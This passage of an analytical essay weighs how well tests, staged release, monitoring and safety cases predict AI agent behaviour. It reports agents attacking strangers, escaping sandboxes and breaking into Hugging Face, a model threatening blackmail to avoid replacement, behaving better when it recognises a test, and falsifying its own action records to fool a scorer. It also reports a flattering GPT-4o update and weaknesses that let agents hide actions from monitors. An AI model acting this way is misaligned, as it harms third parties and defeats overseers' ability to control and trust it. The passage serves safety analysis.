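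AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely AI agents are to attack strangers in contexts other than its tests. The 8% rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary use, but the artificiality of the tests doesn't show that ordinary use is safe either. If normal safeguards reduced the rate a hundredfold, as they could in OpenAI's measurements, it would be 0.08% per run, or about 800 cases in a million runs of equally difficult cybersecurity tasks. This figure is only an illustration, because the hundredfold reduction comes from a different test of a different kind of misbehaviour, and most people give agents very different work.

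### Updates and recognised tests

A developer can change a model's behaviour overnight by changing its weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' ratings of answers, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Its automated tests and a trial with some users had given good results, although a few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI could not have found the problem in the previous version's record, and its tests of the new version did not measure flattery.

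Behaviour can also shift gradually during training. In a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found rising rates of unauthorised communication between agents and of attempts to probe the systems around them. Training rewarded some of this probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July. A test early in such a run would underestimate the problem in the finished model.

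A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an email agent at a fictional company that planned to replace it. The model could try to prevent this by threatening to reveal an executive's affair. It made the threat in about 55% of runs where it had written that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it had written that it might be in a test. Recognising the test may not have caused the difference, because the runs in which the model became suspicious may have differed in other ways. Changing only the signs that reveal a test would give stronger evidence.

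If a model behaves better in tests that it recognises, running more of the same tests will not correct the resulting error. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but never in a recognisable test, will pass every such test, however many are run. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, since an agent might do things in a scenario it believes is fictional that it would not do to real people. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agents knew their actions were real.

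The July agents also responded to the possibility that someone would check their work. According to Wijk and colleagues, at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments. In the cases they saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

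### Regime shifts and responses to new inputs

Most of these failures were not regime shifts in the technical sense. The hundredfold difference between OpenAI's test setting and ChatGPT is an ordinary response to different inputs and controls. AISI's agents mainly did what a persistent agent might do given a hard task, open internet access and few restrictions. OpenAI introduced the flattering model by replacing one set of weights with another, and restoring the old version undid the change, so there was no hysteresis.

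The message board is the best candidate for a regime shift, because its growth fed on itself. A simple model shows how this can work. Let x be the share of running agents that use the board. Other agents discover it by themselves at rate a, and through existing users at rate bx. Runs end at rate c, and new agents replace those that finish:

dx/dt = (a + bx)(1 − x) − cx

With a = 0.001 and c = 1, about 0.2% of agents use the board when b is 0.5, and about 67% use it when b is 3. The share rises steeply around b = c, where each user brings in about one other during its run. This point is the same kind of critical point as in Kauffman's gene networks. But the model has only one attractor for each value of b, so participation falls again if b does.

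In the model, clearing the message board has only a temporary effect as long as b is greater than c. Events before the attack fit this prediction. Agents had been using an earlier board during training, which OpenAI cleared in early July when it rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July, agents had set up a new one. The board's return suggests that the conditions favoured collective activity, but it does not show that collective and separate work were alternative regimes under the same conditions.

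The change from separate to collective work was large and abrupt, and it lasted for days, far longer than most individual actions, so it meets a loose definition of a regime shift. However, OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the conditions were changing too. Activity fell on 12 July after many runs had ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended together. Nobody knows whether the collective activity would have lasted if the same agents had kept running. Researchers using a sealed environment could clear the board while the agents kept running, then separate them properly and check whether they returned to their own tasks.

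Critical slowing down might give some warning when feedback between agents approaches a threshold, but it gives none when a developer switches on internet access or installs new weights. However, the developer knows about such changes in advance and can run new tests before making them.

### Grounds for predicting an agent's behaviour

Developers can release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research in closed environments, then use by employees, then release to outside users, with a safety review between stages. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

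Each stage provides evidence for the next only to the extent that the conditions are similar. If an agent completes 10,000 independent tasks for employees without a serious failure, it could still fail seriously about 3,000 times in 10 million similar tasks after release. New users will also bring tasks that employees never tried. AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* says that new behaviour can "switch on" when developers scale up a safe system, but that gradual scaling is still more likely to work than building a large system from scratch.

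Monitoring requires less foresight, because it aims to catch bad behaviour soon after it starts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors, so their success in the replay is weak evidence that they would catch a different incident.

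An incident in September was a better test of monitoring. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But one success does not show how many incidents the system misses or how many false alarms it raises. Monitors also depend partly on models writing down what they intend to do. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out.

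Outside evaluators can test assumptions that a developer has overlooked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Such a weakness could also disable several safeguards at once, as a flood can disable both a pump and its backup.

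A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. For an AI agent, the context would include the model version, its tools and permissions, the other agents it can reach and the monitoring in place. If any of these changes, someone has to check whether the argument still holds.

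In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

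This difficulty is greatest for a safety case that relies on predicting everything an agent might try. A case based on limiting what the agent can do requires less knowledge of the agent. If agents have no working connection to one another, they cannot organise a joint attack, whatever their reasoning. But such a case still needs evidence that the limits hold. In July, OpenAI treated its agents as isolated, although they all used the same service to install software and could see traces of one another's activity there. Anyone making a safety case for those tests would have had to explain why that service did not connect the agents.
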